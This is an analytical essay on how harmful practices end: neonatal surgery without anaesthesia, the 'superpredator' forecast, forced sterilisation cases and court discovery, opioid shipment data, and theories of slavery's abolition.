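Jill Lawson's son Jeffrey was born prematurely and had heart surgery in 1985 at a children's hospital in Washington, with only a drug to keep him still. He died later that year. When Lawson learned how the surgeons had operated, she wrote dozens of letters asking for a review of the policy and received many condescending replies. In August 1986 the Washington Post published her story, and dozens of other news reports followed.

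British paediatricians gave Anand a prize in the same year, but other doctors' response to his work was lukewarm, according to the summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*. The public response in 1987 was worse. The Daily Mail attacked him and his colleagues for operating on babies without proper anaesthesia, and some members of Parliament accused them of experimenting on helpless infants. The babies in the comparison group had received the treatment that many hospitals gave routinely, and the other eight had received better treatment. British newspapers eventually printed apologies.

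Several doctors made similar criticisms in letters to the Lancet, saying that the researchers had studied an inadequate technique. The researchers replied that the technique was well accepted. The trial was ethically defensible only because the profession regarded the comparison treatment as normal care, so a critic who thought the trial cruel had good reason to think ordinary practice cruel too.

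In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible for operations on babies. The academy cited recent research showing that even premature babies could feel deep pain, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*. That year the journal *Anesthesiology* also published an editorial on the need to anaesthetise premature infants.

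It is hard to say how much of this was due to Anand. Tyler, writing a year later, says American concern arose from information unrelated to Anand's study. He doesn't say what the information was, but Lawson's story had been in the American press for a year before the academy's statement. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, judges that personal stories like hers mattered as much as the research. In *Why is pain in children ignored?* (Oxford University Press, 2013), the psychologist Patrick McGrath credits Lawson with destroying the practice and concludes from the later history that science was not enough.

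Harvard Medical School gives a different account, in which the practice lasted mainly because so few researchers had challenged the idea behind it. That explains some of the delay, but the school also reports that many clinicians in the 1980s ignored textbooks that already recommended anaesthesia. Anand and Hickey mention an earlier paper showing that opioid anaesthesia was safe in premature babies. The paper justified the technique by "philosophic objections" to the alternative and gave no physiological reason for it. Doctors who shared those objections could already use a safe method, but the rest had no medical reason to adopt it until Anand measured the harm.

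Some doctors were already changing their practice before either Lawson or Anand became known. At Great Ormond Street, the share of newborns who received opioids after surgery rose from 9.7 to 27.2 per cent between 1980 and 1984. This rise suggests that the trial and the newspaper stories sped up a change already under way.

Other clinicians denied that much had needed to change. In 1991 the assistant director of a neonatal unit in Long Beach, California, wrote to the Los Angeles Times about an article that said almost all premature babies had until recently had surgery without any anaesthetic. The letter, *Search for Relief From Pain*, called the statement "totally baseless". The writer could vouch for only one unit, but "almost all" may well have been too strong. Tyler thought most hospitals had, for ethical reasons, stopped using muscle relaxants alone, though he described the Liverpool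 technique as a standard one for newborns. But the 77 per cent figure for the ductus operation is hard to reconcile with the claim that any doctor or nurse in the field would have known better.

Nurses and doctors at the bedside may have known that newborns feel pain and gone along with the practice anyway. Anne Fletcher, of the Children's Hospital National Medical Center in Washington, wrote an editorial to accompany Anand and Hickey's review. Surgeons at her hospital had operated on Jeffrey Lawson. In the passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Researchers Study Babies' Sensitivity to Pain* (1987), she asks by whom it was ever assumed that newborns feel little pain, and answers, "Certainly not by those of us at the bedside". Fletcher noted that much of the research had appeared in journals that doctors who treat newborns do not normally read, and she did not blame barbarism or indifference.

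The change in surgery lasted. In *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management Over the Past 20 Years*, 96 per cent of the physicians surveyed in 2000 and 99 per cent of those surveyed in 2019 said they gave newborns painkillers or sedatives after major operations. Smaller procedures changed more slowly. Time magazine reported a study of 151 premature babies in intensive care who had an average of 14 painful procedures a day, and only a third of the babies got appropriate pain treatment. In 2013 McGrath still complained that doctors circumcised babies without pain relief, although researchers had shown decades earlier that a local anaesthetic helped. He has the stronger case that evidence alone is not enough, because the evidence on needles and circumcision was good too, but no scandal comparable to Lawson's had forced doctors to act on it.

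### The superpredator forecast

Statistics can also help create an error. In November 1995 John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, warned in the Weekly Standard that tens of thousands of remorseless young criminals, whom he called super-predators, were about to appear on American streets. His article, *The Coming of the Super-Predators*, relied on a study of 10,000 boys born in 1945 who had lived in Philadelphia from the age of 10 to 18. About 6 per cent of them had committed five or more crimes before they turned 18, and these boys were responsible for more than half of the serious crimes committed by the whole group.

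The forecast was simple arithmetic. The United States would have 500,000 more boys aged 14 to 17 by 2000, and DiIulio, following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, took 6 per cent of that number to predict at least 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers". He added that each generation of crime-prone boys had been about three times as dangerous as the one before, and estimated that the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles, against nearly 58,000 in 1991. The next spring, in City Journal's *My Black Crime Problem, and Ours*, he raised the forecast to 270,000 more young predators than in 1990 and wrote that as many as half of the super-predators could be young black males.

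The study did not support the conclusion. It described boys with five or more offences of any kind, not murderers in particular. DiIulio also had no evidence that the share would stay at 6 per cent among children then in nursery school, or that their violence would keep multiplying. He relied instead on a theory of "moral poverty", the idea that children were growing up with fewer and fewer adults to teach them right from wrong.

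But the fear had a real basis. The rate at which juveniles committed homicide rose from about 10 per 100,000 in 1985 to about 30 in 1993, according to *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae* (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012). Researchers later attributed the rise to gangs, the drug trade and the spread of guns. The criminologist James Fox predicted a "bloodbath" when the next group of children grew up. The presidential candidate Bob Dole and Hillary Clinton both used DiIulio's word, "superpredator".

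By then juvenile homicide was already falling, and by 2000 the rate was back to about 9.5 per 100,000. Police arrested more juveniles for murder between 1992 and 1995 than in the decade from 2000 to 2009. The number of teenagers grew quickly between 1994 and 1997, as DiIulio had said it would, but juvenile crime and arrests declined. He told Retro Report, a news organisation that revisits old stories, that the forecast was off by a factor of four, because youth violence had doubled and he had expected it to double again, but it halved.

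DiIulio admitted the mistake sooner than most people do. "Thank God we were wrong," he told the New York Times in 2001. Pacific Standard's *Five Studies* quotes this remark and his apology for any unintended consequences. In 2012 he, Fox and Wilson were among 46 academics who signed a brief by Fagan and colleagues to the US Supreme Court arguing that the superpredator was a myth. DiIulio thought the brief's arguments somewhat one-sided but agreed with its conclusion. He had also argued from the start for building churches instead of jails, but few of the politicians who used the word "superpredator" repeated that advice.

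The laws were slower to change. Between 1992 and 1999 nearly every state made it easier to try or punish juveniles as adults. DiIulio cannot have caused all of this, because 48 states changed their laws on violent juveniles between 1992 and 1995, and his article appeared only at the end of that period. But the forecast gave legislators a reason to continue after crime had begun to fall. Steve Drizin, a lawyer who defended teenagers in Chicago, told The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020) that the word "superpredator" also had "a profound effect" on how judges and prosecutors saw his clients.

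Buchanan and Powell's account fits the beginning of this episode well, but the end less well. A false belief about danger, applied largely to young black men, helped people accept that a child of 13 could face an adult's punishment. By about the year 2000 the count had refuted the forecast, but states kept imposing mandatory life sentences without parole on juveniles until the Supreme Court forbade them in *Miller v. Alabama* in 2012. The Court later applied the ruling to more than 2,000 people already serving such sentences.

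Even then, the Court did not ban life without parole for juveniles. Marshall (2019), in *Miller v. Alabama and the Problem of Prediction*, points out that it reserved the sentence for the rare juvenile whose crime reflects "irreparable corruption". A judge who applied that standard had to predict whether a teenager would still be dangerous decades later. Criminologists had just failed at the easier task of predicting how a whole generation would behave.

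The laws' supporters also suggested that crime had fallen because the laws worked. Counting crimes cannot settle this, for the same reason that counting could not settle what anaesthesia did to babies. Fagan and colleagues replied that the share of juveniles in custody fell by 24 per cent between 1997 and 2007, when crime should have risen again if the supporters were right, and that researchers had not found that life sentences deterred juveniles. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a randomised trial, because no legislature assigns harsh and lenient laws to its counties at random, so a legislator who wanted to keep the laws could still believe that they had saved lives.

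### Who decides what to count

The people who hold a consensus usually decide what to measure, and they can choose measures that make it look good. Anaesthetists judged the Liverpool technique very safe because they looked at whether babies survived the operation and the hours after it. By that standard it was safe. The harm appeared only when Anand measured hormones and followed the babies for several days.

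The belief that babies felt little pain was partly a product of research. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces its development between 1890 and 1950 among students of child development, behavioural psychologists and paediatricians, all of whom observed children for a living. In the early pinprick studies, researchers counted a purposeful withdrawal of the limb as a sign of pain, but newborns lack the muscle control to make one. Anyone who accepted that definition would have concluded that newborns felt little pain, however many they tested.

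Choosing a better measure does not fully solve the problem. Tyler complained in 1988 that doctors had no validated way to assess pain in infants and relied largely on a nurse's intuition. But numbers can also mislead, as pain scores later did when they encouraged doctors to prescribe too many opioids to adults. Arrest figures, which helped refute the superpredator forecast, partly reflect who the police choose to arrest. No measurement can show that a person's suffering matters, and Anand could change his colleagues' minds because they already wanted the babies to recover.

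Randomised trials and replication by outsiders limit how much the holders of a consensus can control. In a randomised trial, a doctor who favours one treatment cannot give it to the healthiest patients, and researchers who name their outcomes in advance cannot pick the flattering ones afterwards. Anand's first trial left the usual technique exactly as its users gave it and changed one thing, so those users could dispute the size of the study but could not easily say that he had rigged the comparison.

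Later researchers tested the limits of Anand's conclusion. Yuki and colleagues describe a study by Duncan and others of 40 infants and children having heart surgery, who received one of five doses of fentanyl, from 2 to 150 micrograms per kilogram. Stress hormones and blood sugar rose significantly at the lowest dose, which agrees with Anand's findings. But 25 to 50 micrograms per kilogram was enough to suppress the response, so the very high doses that some doctors had adopted after the early trials added little. Researchers who only wanted to confirm the new consensus would have had no reason to look for that limit.

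These safeguards work best in medicine, where a profession has promised a result and a researcher can vary the treatment. They also require somebody to want the answer. Surgeons had operated on newborns for decades before Anand ran his trials, and the evidence was missing because nobody had collected it, not because anybody had suppressed it. In other cases the figures exist but outsiders cannot see them. American newspapers, for example, had to go to court for the records of how many opioid pills companies had shipped to each county.

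## The view that courts and reporters must force the facts out

American law requires drug companies to report every opioid pill they ship to a pharmacy, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps the figures. For years hardly anyone else could see them. People who credit courts and reporters with exposing moral errors would say this is typical, because those responsible for a harmful practice tend to hold the best evidence about it and have the most to lose if it gets out. A victim may not know that many others were harmed in the same way, and researchers can't count cases if they can't see the records. On this view, the error lasts until someone forces the institution to hand over its files or publishes them without its permission.

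### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Suppose a woman sues an American hospital because its surgeons sterilised her without her consent. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* requires the lawyers for both sides to meet first and draw up a plan. Within 14 days of the meeting, each side must name the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. These disclosures seldom reveal much, because the hospital does not yet have to produce anything that would hurt its case.

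The woman's lawyer then asks for the rest. The lawyer can demand any material relevant to a claim or defence, even if it would be inadmissible at trial, as long as no legal privilege protects it and the demand is proportionate to what is at stake. The hospital has 30 days to reply in writing and must give specific reasons for any objection, according to the rule in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*. The lawyer can also send written questions and examine the surgeon under oath before the trial. If the hospital withholds a letter as privileged, it must disclose that the letter exists and describe it well enough for the lawyer to challenge the privilege. If it disobeys a court order to produce something, the judge can fine it or treat the disputed fact as proved.

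Suppose the files show that the surgeons sterilised 200 other women in the same way. The woman and her lawyer now know this, but the public doesn't. The two sides normally exchange such documents in private, and outsiders see them mainly if a lawyer files them with the court or uses them at trial. A judge who finds good cause can also issue a protective order forbidding the parties to share them. The rules list embarrassment among the harms such an order may prevent.

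### Reporters and court files

In 2002 the Boston Globe revealed that the Catholic Church had covered up the sexual abuse of children by priests. Its reporters noticed the pattern by counting the lawsuits against individual priests, and learned of the cover-up from internal church documents that lawyers had attached to court motions. The legal scholar Roy Shapira argues in *Law as Source* (2018) that the courts and the newspaper needed each other. The courts had been settling and sealing cases for years, and would probably have continued if the Globe hadn't intervened. But the Globe needed the lawsuits to report on the bishops who protected the abusers, rather than only on the abusers themselves.

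To find out how common this is, Shapira interviewed 40 investigative reporters and examined the 25 projects that won the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting between 1995 and 2015. Legal sources played some part in 23 of them. In 13, at least some of the story could not have appeared without these sources. But Shapira counts documents obtained under freedom-of-information laws as legal sources, and four of the 13 relied mainly on those. Lawsuits or regulators' investigations were essential to the other nine, about a third of all the winners. That is a large share, though most of the winning reporters could have told their story without evidence that a court or regulator had extracted.

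Shapira thinks prizewinning stories understate reporters' dependence on the law, because prize juries prefer original digging to stories that follow an official investigation. A sample of published stories can't show which ones reporters missed, but the few winners that barely used legal sources offer a hint. They concerned Walmart's bribes in Mexico and American soldiers' killing of civilians in Korea and Vietnam, and in each case the people harmed had little chance of suing in an American court. Shapira infers that reporters who rely on lawsuits will tend to overlook wrongs whose victims don't sue, out of poverty, shame or ignorance. People who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, for example, could not sue over a chemical in their drinking water before they knew it existed.

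### Rosenberg's doubts about courts

In *The Hollow Hope*, first published in 1991, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg (2023) argues that courts can rarely bring about significant social reform by themselves. Judges have to work within existing law, they hesitate to defy politicians, and they depend on other officials to carry out their orders. His best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools. Ten years later, only about one in a hundred black children in the South went to school with white children. The share rose quickly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold federal money from segregated schools, and a 1965 law that gave schools much more of that money, which made the threat of losing it stronger.

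Some critics reply that the Supreme Court should have ordered faster change. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, Rosenberg answers that little happened even when the Court used clear and forceful language about voting and transport. Others say that *Brown* inspired the civil rights movement or changed people's minds. Rosenberg expected to find such indirect effects when he began his book, but he reports that opinion surveys and the other evidence he examined did not support them. He adds that lawsuits use money and effort that reformers could have spent on politics.

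He also predicted that if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion, the number of legal abortions would fall only modestly in the long run. The Court overturned it in 2022. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, counted just over a million abortions in 2023, more than in any year for a decade. The national total has so far held up even better than he expected, although many women now have to travel to another state or order pills by post.

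Rosenberg's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. It covers only lawsuits that try to extend basic rights or goods to large groups nationwide, and he grants that lawsuits over asbestos, cars and tobacco changed what Americans could buy. Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, reads the book as a challenge to people with more faith in courts to specify the conditions under which they expect courts to bring about change.

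Rosenberg and Shapira disagree less than they appear to. Rosenberg studied what happens after judges give orders, and Shapira studied what happens to the evidence that lawsuits produce. A school board can ignore an order to desegregate, but once readers have seen a letter in the newspaper, a bishop cannot make them forget it. Rosenberg's findings are still a warning for anyone who relies on disclosure, because people in power can read damning evidence and do nothing.

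### Buck v. Bell

Discovery also depends on the lawyers on each side wanting to win. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise inmates who were likely to pass on insanity, epilepsy or "feeblemindedness", a vague label for low intelligence. The Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old inmate, to be sterilised first. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," referring to Buck, her mother and her baby daughter.

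The law gave Buck a guardian, a hearing, a right of appeal and a lawyer. Paul Lombardo searched the private papers of the Colony's lawyer and the minutes of the Colony's board, and concluded in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985) that Buck's own lawyer had lost the case on purpose.

The Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, wanted the courts to approve the law before anyone operated under it because he had already faced a real lawsuit. Willie Mallory, a patient he had sterilised, sued him in 1917. The jury accepted his defence that the operation was medical treatment, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. A colleague later recalled that the case had frightened every superintendent in the state. Priddy kept operating but began to give "pelvic disease" as the reason for each operation. Although Mallory lost, she did more to hinder eugenic sterilisation in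 Virginia than Buck's lawyer did.

That lawyer was Irving Whitehead. He had been friends since boyhood with Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the law and now represented the Colony. Whitehead had also sat on the Colony's board, where he had approved Priddy's requests to sterilise patients. The Colony had named a building after him, and it paid his fees for defending Buck.

At the trial in November 1924, Strode called eight witnesses from the area around Buck's home and presented four experts. One of the experts, the eugenicist Harry Laughlin, had never examined her and relied on a description Priddy had mailed him. Whitehead called no witnesses. Of the eleven people who testified in court, seven had never met Buck or would not give an opinion about her mental condition. Her school records would have helped her. She had reached the sixth grade in five years, and a teacher had written "very good"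 about her conduct and lessons.

The evidence for Buck's supposed immorality was that she had a child and no husband. In a 1982 interview, Buck said that a nephew of her foster mother had raped her. Her foster parents had asked the authorities to commit her while she was pregnant. Their statements about her contradicted each other, but Whitehead did not call them to explain.

When the case went to Virginia's highest court, Strode filed a 44-page brief and Whitehead filed one of barely eight pages. The strongest evidence against Whitehead is in the minutes of a December 1925 board meeting, where he and Strode appeared together and advised the Colony that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Whitehead challenged the science of eugenics only when he asked for a rehearing, after the Court had ruled and people had protested. He evidently knew the argument and had chosen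 not to use it earlier.

The friendships alone would prove little, since lawyers in a small place often know each other, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for advising a client's opponents in this way. It is less certain that an honest lawyer would have defeated the law. He could probably have shown that Buck was the wrong patient, but the Colony could then have picked another. Still, courts in several other states had already struck down similar laws, as Strode himself told the board, so an honest challenge to the law would have had a reasonable chance.

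In the ten years after the ruling, 20 states passed sterilisation laws, most closely modelled on Virginia's. Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 people before it stopped in 1972. The proof of Whitehead's conduct was in the papers of the men involved. Lombardo published it eleven years after the state repealed the 1924 act.

### Courts in the 1970s

A lawsuit could reveal a great deal when the two sides were real opponents. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and had signed the consent form with an X. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, sued on the family's behalf. The next year a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, found that federal programmes had paid for the sterilisation of between 100,000 and 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had threatened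 to cut off some people's welfare benefits unless they agreed to be sterilised. He barred the government from paying to sterilise minors or anyone who could not legally consent.

Other judges heard real disputes and still accepted compulsory sterilisation, even as the practice was dying out. North Carolina's Eugenics Board approved its last operations in 1974, after about 7,600 sterilisations. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court upheld a newer law that let judges order the sterilisation of people with mental disabilities, partly on the ground that the state could prevent the birth of children who would become a burden on it. A federal court upheld most of the same law that year.

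A neighbour raped Elaine Riddick when she was 13, and in 1968, after she gave birth, doctors sterilised her with the board's approval. She sued the state with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, but in 1983 a jury found against her. The jury had to decide only whether officials had wronged her, so it did not rule on their treatment of thousands of others.

### Zaremba's articles in Sweden

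Historians had already published the facts in Sweden, so nobody had to force them out. Gunnar Broberg and Mattias Tydén's book on the country's sterilisations came out in 1991, and the journalist Bosse Lindquist covered the subject on Swedish radio at about the same time. Few people outside the universities took much notice. In 1996 the government refused to compensate Maria Nordin for her sterilisation in 1943 because the operation had been lawful. Her school had thought her backward, but by her own account she could not see the blackboard and her family could not afford glasses.

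In August 1997 Maciej Zaremba published two long articles in *Dagens Nyheter*, Sweden's leading morning newspaper. He argued that the sterilisations had grown out of the same ideals as the Swedish welfare state, whose builders wanted fit and productive citizens, and he accused the country of forgetting its victims. Newspapers around the world repeated the story within days, often comparing Sweden to Nazi Germany. The government that had turned Nordin away appointed an inquiry, and in 1999 parliament offered 175,000 kronor (then about 20,000 dollars) to each person the state had sterilised against their will. About 1,600 people received the money.

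Swedish historians complained that Zaremba and the foreign reporters who followed him had overstated the racial motive. Ideas about race did influence Swedish eugenics, especially in the 1920s and 1930s, and officials sometimes cited a person's Traveller origins as a reason to sterilise them. But most supporters of the laws talked about the cost of poor relief and about children whose parents could not look after them. Many of the sterilised women, particularly in later years, wanted the operation because they were ill or exhausted or already had several children.

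The critics also thought it unfair to blame the Social Democrats, who governed for most of the period. The other main parties had voted for the laws too. When parliament agreed in 1921 to set up a State Institute for Racial Biology, the leaders of the Conservatives and the Social Democrats both backed the proposal.

The critics were largely right on both points. But Zaremba's main charge still holds, because many of the operations did involve compulsion or pressure. Uncomfortably, a careful book had no visible effect on the government in six years, while a more one-sided account moved it within weeks. Zaremba may have succeeded because he accused somebody, because he wrote for a newspaper that ministers read, or because foreign coverage embarrassed them. Whatever the reason, Sweden's problem in 1997 was a lack of attention, which discovery could not have helped with.

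### The sealed files in North Carolina

North Carolina law kept the Eugenics Board's records secret to protect patients' privacy, which also protected the board. The historian Johanna Schoen gained access to the records for her research and later shared what she had found with the *Winston-Salem Journal*, which published a series called "Against Their Will" in December 2002.

Its reporters could compare thousands of cases, which Riddick's jury could not do. The files showed that social workers had proposed people for sterilisation, that the board had approved most of the petitions, often after only a few minutes' discussion, and that by the 1960s most of those it sterilised were black. The reporters also found survivors, including Riddick, who were willing to talk. Governor Mike Easley apologised within days, and the legislature repealed the sterilisation law the following spring.

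The state took much longer to pay. Riddick and others told their stories again at a public hearing in 2011, a compensation bill failed in 2012, and in 2013 the legislature set aside 10 million dollars, the first such fund in the United States. Only about 220 people qualified. Many victims had died by then. Others could prove they had been sterilised but got nothing, because the state paid only for operations the board had authorised, and a county official or local doctor had arranged theirs without going through the board.

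### Japan's Supreme Court

Japan's Eugenic Protection Law was in force from 1948 to 1996. Doctors sterilised about 25,000 people under it, some 16,500 of them without consent, and the youngest were nine years old. For two decades after the law ended, the government told victims who asked for redress that the operations had been legal at the time.

In January 2018 a woman in her sixties sued the state in Sendai. Doctors had sterilised her at 15 because of an intellectual disability. Her family had obtained a record of the operation from the prefecture, but many other victims could not get theirs, because officials had lost or destroyed most of the files that named individuals. Others sued after her. In 2019 parliament offered each victim 3.2 million yen (about 29,000 dollars). A month later the Sendai court ruled that the sterilisation law had been unconstitutional but that the plaintiffs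 had sued too late, because Japanese law generally barred claims made more than 20 years after the harm.

On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court held that the law had violated the constitution from the beginning. It also refused to let the state rely on the 20-year limit, because that would be extremely unjust when the state had promoted the operations and then denied for years that it owed anything. The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, apologised to the victims in person that month, and in October parliament raised the payment to 15 million yen.

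Rosenberg's theory doesn't cover Japan, but the case fits it fairly well. The practice had ended 28 years before the ruling without the judges' help, and parliament had already apologised and paid some compensation. The ruling did have an effect of its own, because it removed the government's main legal defence, and compensation then rose almost fivefold. But the judgment depended on plaintiffs who had lived long enough to sue and whose operations somebody could prove.

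### The opioid shipments

By 2018 about 1,300 American cities, counties and tribes were suing the companies that had made, distributed and sold opioid painkillers while doctors prescribed them far too freely. Judge Dan Polster, who handled the combined cases in Ohio, ordered the DEA to give the plaintiffs its shipment data. The agency objected that disclosure would interfere with law enforcement and harm the companies' business. Polster rejected both objections because the newest figures were more than three years old. With the data, the plaintiffs could identify companies they had not known about and drop others they had sued by mistake.

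A protective order kept the figures from everyone else. The *Washington Post* and HD Media, which owns the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* in West Virginia, asked three of the counties for copies under state public-records laws. The companies and the DEA opposed the requests with much the same arguments Polster had rejected before, and this time he accepted them. The newspapers appealed. They could point to West Virginia, where a state court had earlier released much of the data for that state, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Opioid data should be disclosed in public health lawsuit, media coalition argues*.

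In June 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the newspapers in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. It held that Polster had abused his discretion by keeping the data from the public, and it set aside both the protective order and his permission to file court papers under seal. He could still withhold particular items for good reason, but not impose a "blanket wholesale ban on disclosure". According to The Ironton Tribune's *U.S. appeals court says judge went too far on drug data order*, one of the three judges disagreed about the database but not about the sealed papers.

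The following month, the *Post* published the figures for 2006 to 2012 in a database that other newsrooms and researchers could use. Companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in those seven years. Six companies had distributed three-quarters of them, according to KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade*. The total later rose to more than 100 billion when two more years of data were added. Even that total undercounts the opioid pills shipped to pharmacies, because the two drugs made up only three-quarters of them, as Big Local News' *The Opioid Files of the Washington Post ARCOS Data Covering 2006-2012* (2019) notes.

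The figures drew attention to companies other than Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which reporters and politicians had treated as the main villain. CNN (2019) reported that Purdue had made only 3.3 per cent of the pills, while two makers of generic drugs, SpecGx and Actavis Pharma, had made more than two-thirds. The largest distributor, McKesson, had handled 14.1 billion pills, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens 12.6 billion. But pill counts don't account for strength, and OxyContin was often very strong. When the news organisation ProPublica adjusted for strength, Purdue's share rose to about 16 per cent.

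The companies answered that they had been filling prescriptions written by licensed doctors. Shipment records alone cannot refute this, but they can show that a small town received far more pills than its patients could have needed. The DEA had been receiving these figures all along, so the secrecy had hidden the DEA's failure as well as the companies' conduct.

Overprescribing had peaked in about 2012, before the data was published, so publication did not end it. Publication also contributed little to the later settlement, which became final in 2022 and in which McKesson and two other distributors agreed to pay up to 21 billion dollars. The newspapers' lawsuit made the data public, but the plaintiffs had obtained it through discovery and had been using it since 2018.

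### What settlements hide

The shipment figures show how many pills the companies sold, but only internal documents can show what their managers knew. Courts had some of these documents long before the public did. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001 and obtained evidence about how the company had marketed OxyContin. A judge allowed the parties to file it under seal, and Purdue settled in 2004 for $10 million. Kentucky sued in 2007 and settled in 2015 for $24 million, and the settlement required the state to destroy its copies of Purdue's documents.

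One copy of the file remained under seal at a courthouse in Kentucky. It included the testimony of Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue and a member of the family that owned it. The medical news site STAT went to court for the file in 2016, and Purdue resisted for more than three years. In 2019 ProPublica and STAT published a leaked copy of the testimony. The testimony showed that in 1997 Sackler had supported a decision not to correct doctors who wrongly believed that OxyContin was weaker than morphine.

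Shapira explains why such secrets are common even when a plaintiff has found damning evidence. A company will pay extra to avoid bad publicity, so the plaintiff can offer silence in return for more money. Someone with medical bills may reasonably care more about the money than about warning strangers. The judge could refuse to seal the file, but courts assess judges by how quickly they clear their cases, and a settlement clears a case. All three may be acting sensibly, yet future patients don't learn about the danger. In 2019 Reuters examined the largest American lawsuits over defective products from the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of them.

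There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. Some victims want privacy as much as the defendant does, and more disputes might go to trial if companies could not pay for secrecy. Defenders of sealed settlements also say that the public could not learn much from a single case, because a company may settle a claim that has no merit. Shapira replies that investigative reporters look at many cases together. The Globe could document the Church's cover-up because one lawyer, Mitchell Garabedian, refused to sign secret settlements and fought case after case.

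Shapira proposes a modest reform that would let the parties hide the sum they agreed on, which tells a reporter little, but would keep their names and the nature of the complaint public. Reporters could then still see a pattern of complaints. The reform would not have revealed what Sackler knew, because that was in documents the two sides had exchanged in discovery, and the presumption of public access to such documents is much weaker.

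Several later opioid settlements went further, requiring companies to publish their documents as well as pay. They include agreements with the drug maker Mallinckrodt and with McKinsey, a consulting firm that had advised Purdue on how to sell more OxyContin. Since 2021, the University of California, San Francisco, and Johns Hopkins University have put millions of these documents online in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, where anyone can search them. In November 2025, a judge approved Purdue's bankruptcy plan, under which the company and the Sackler family are to pay about $7.4 billion and release more than 30 million documents. At one minute per document, one person working full time would need about 250 years to read them all.

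## The view that a practice falls when a substitute appears

On one view, people keep a harmful practice as long as they cannot see how to manage without it, and drop it once a substitute appears. Many such practices meet a need. Planters wanted people to cut sugar cane, and the staff of crowded asylums wanted some way to calm violent patients. A doctor who learns from the opioid companies' files how they misled her still needs something to give patients in pain. If this view is right, testimony and statistics matter less than they seem to, because people who depend on a practice will disbelieve the evidence against it, or believe it and carry on.

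### Pleasants on slavery

In *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery*, the philosopher Nigel Pleasants (2018) argues that people who condemn slavery today have no better moral faculties than the people who once accepted it. He quotes the historian Thomas Haskell, who wrote that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate, thought slavery an intolerable evil. One exception was Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who condemned slaveholding in the fourth century. But if slavery had survived only because people lacked compassion, more than a handful of the many compassionate people in the ancient and medieval world should have condemned it.

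Pleasants thinks people accepted slavery because they could not imagine doing without it. They could see that it was cruel, and they pitied slaves, but they thought it was a natural and necessary part of any society. Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he did not expect that to happen.

Pleasants finds the same habit today in attitudes to driving. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, yet hardly anyone asks whether driving might be wrong. He does not claim that it is, but he thinks people have strong reasons to ask.

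On this account, a substitute must already be available and must not leave people much worse off. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) quotes these conditions from an earlier paper by Pleasants, who says wage labour met them in the case of slavery. Once people could point to wage labour, critics of slavery were making a practical proposal rather than only deploring a fact of life.

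The obvious difficulty is that wage labour is very old. Athenians and Romans hired workers, and free labourers did most of the farm work in England long before anyone campaigned against the slave trade. Pleasants can reply that people did not yet see hired labour as a general replacement for slaves. That may be right, but it makes the thesis hard to test unless we can date this change in thinking without relying on when people began to object to slavery. Adam Smith provides some evidence of this kind. In 1776, eleven years before the London abolition society began its work, he argued that free workers cost less in the end than slaves, although the planters, who knew more about growing sugar, did not believe him.

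The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams is less forgiving, and argues that people who benefit from a practice choose not to find out what is wrong with it. Pleasants accepts that self-interest plays a part but thinks the ignorance is mostly social in origin and often excusable. Both would expect a good substitute to help, but they differ over how much to blame the people who lived before it arrived.

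### What abolition cost Britain

Abolition may have won support partly because it cost Britain little. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian plantations had been in decline since American independence. They produced more sugar than they could sell, and British manufacturers resented the duties that protected the plantations from competitors. On his account, Parliament ended a system that no longer suited the country's most powerful economic interests.

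Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in 1977 that the slave trade and the sugar colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. He called the ban "econocide". An essay in The New York Review of Books accepts his finding and concludes that abolition generally went against economic self-interest. Williams still has defenders, among them the economic historian Joseph Inikori, but Drescher's figures are a serious problem for the claim that slavery was no longer profitable.

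Britain then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 Britons died in this campaign and that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Most of that cost came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, not naval spending, so the estimate depends on what the sugar colonies would have earned otherwise. But even half that share of national income would be more than most rich countries now spend on foreign aid.

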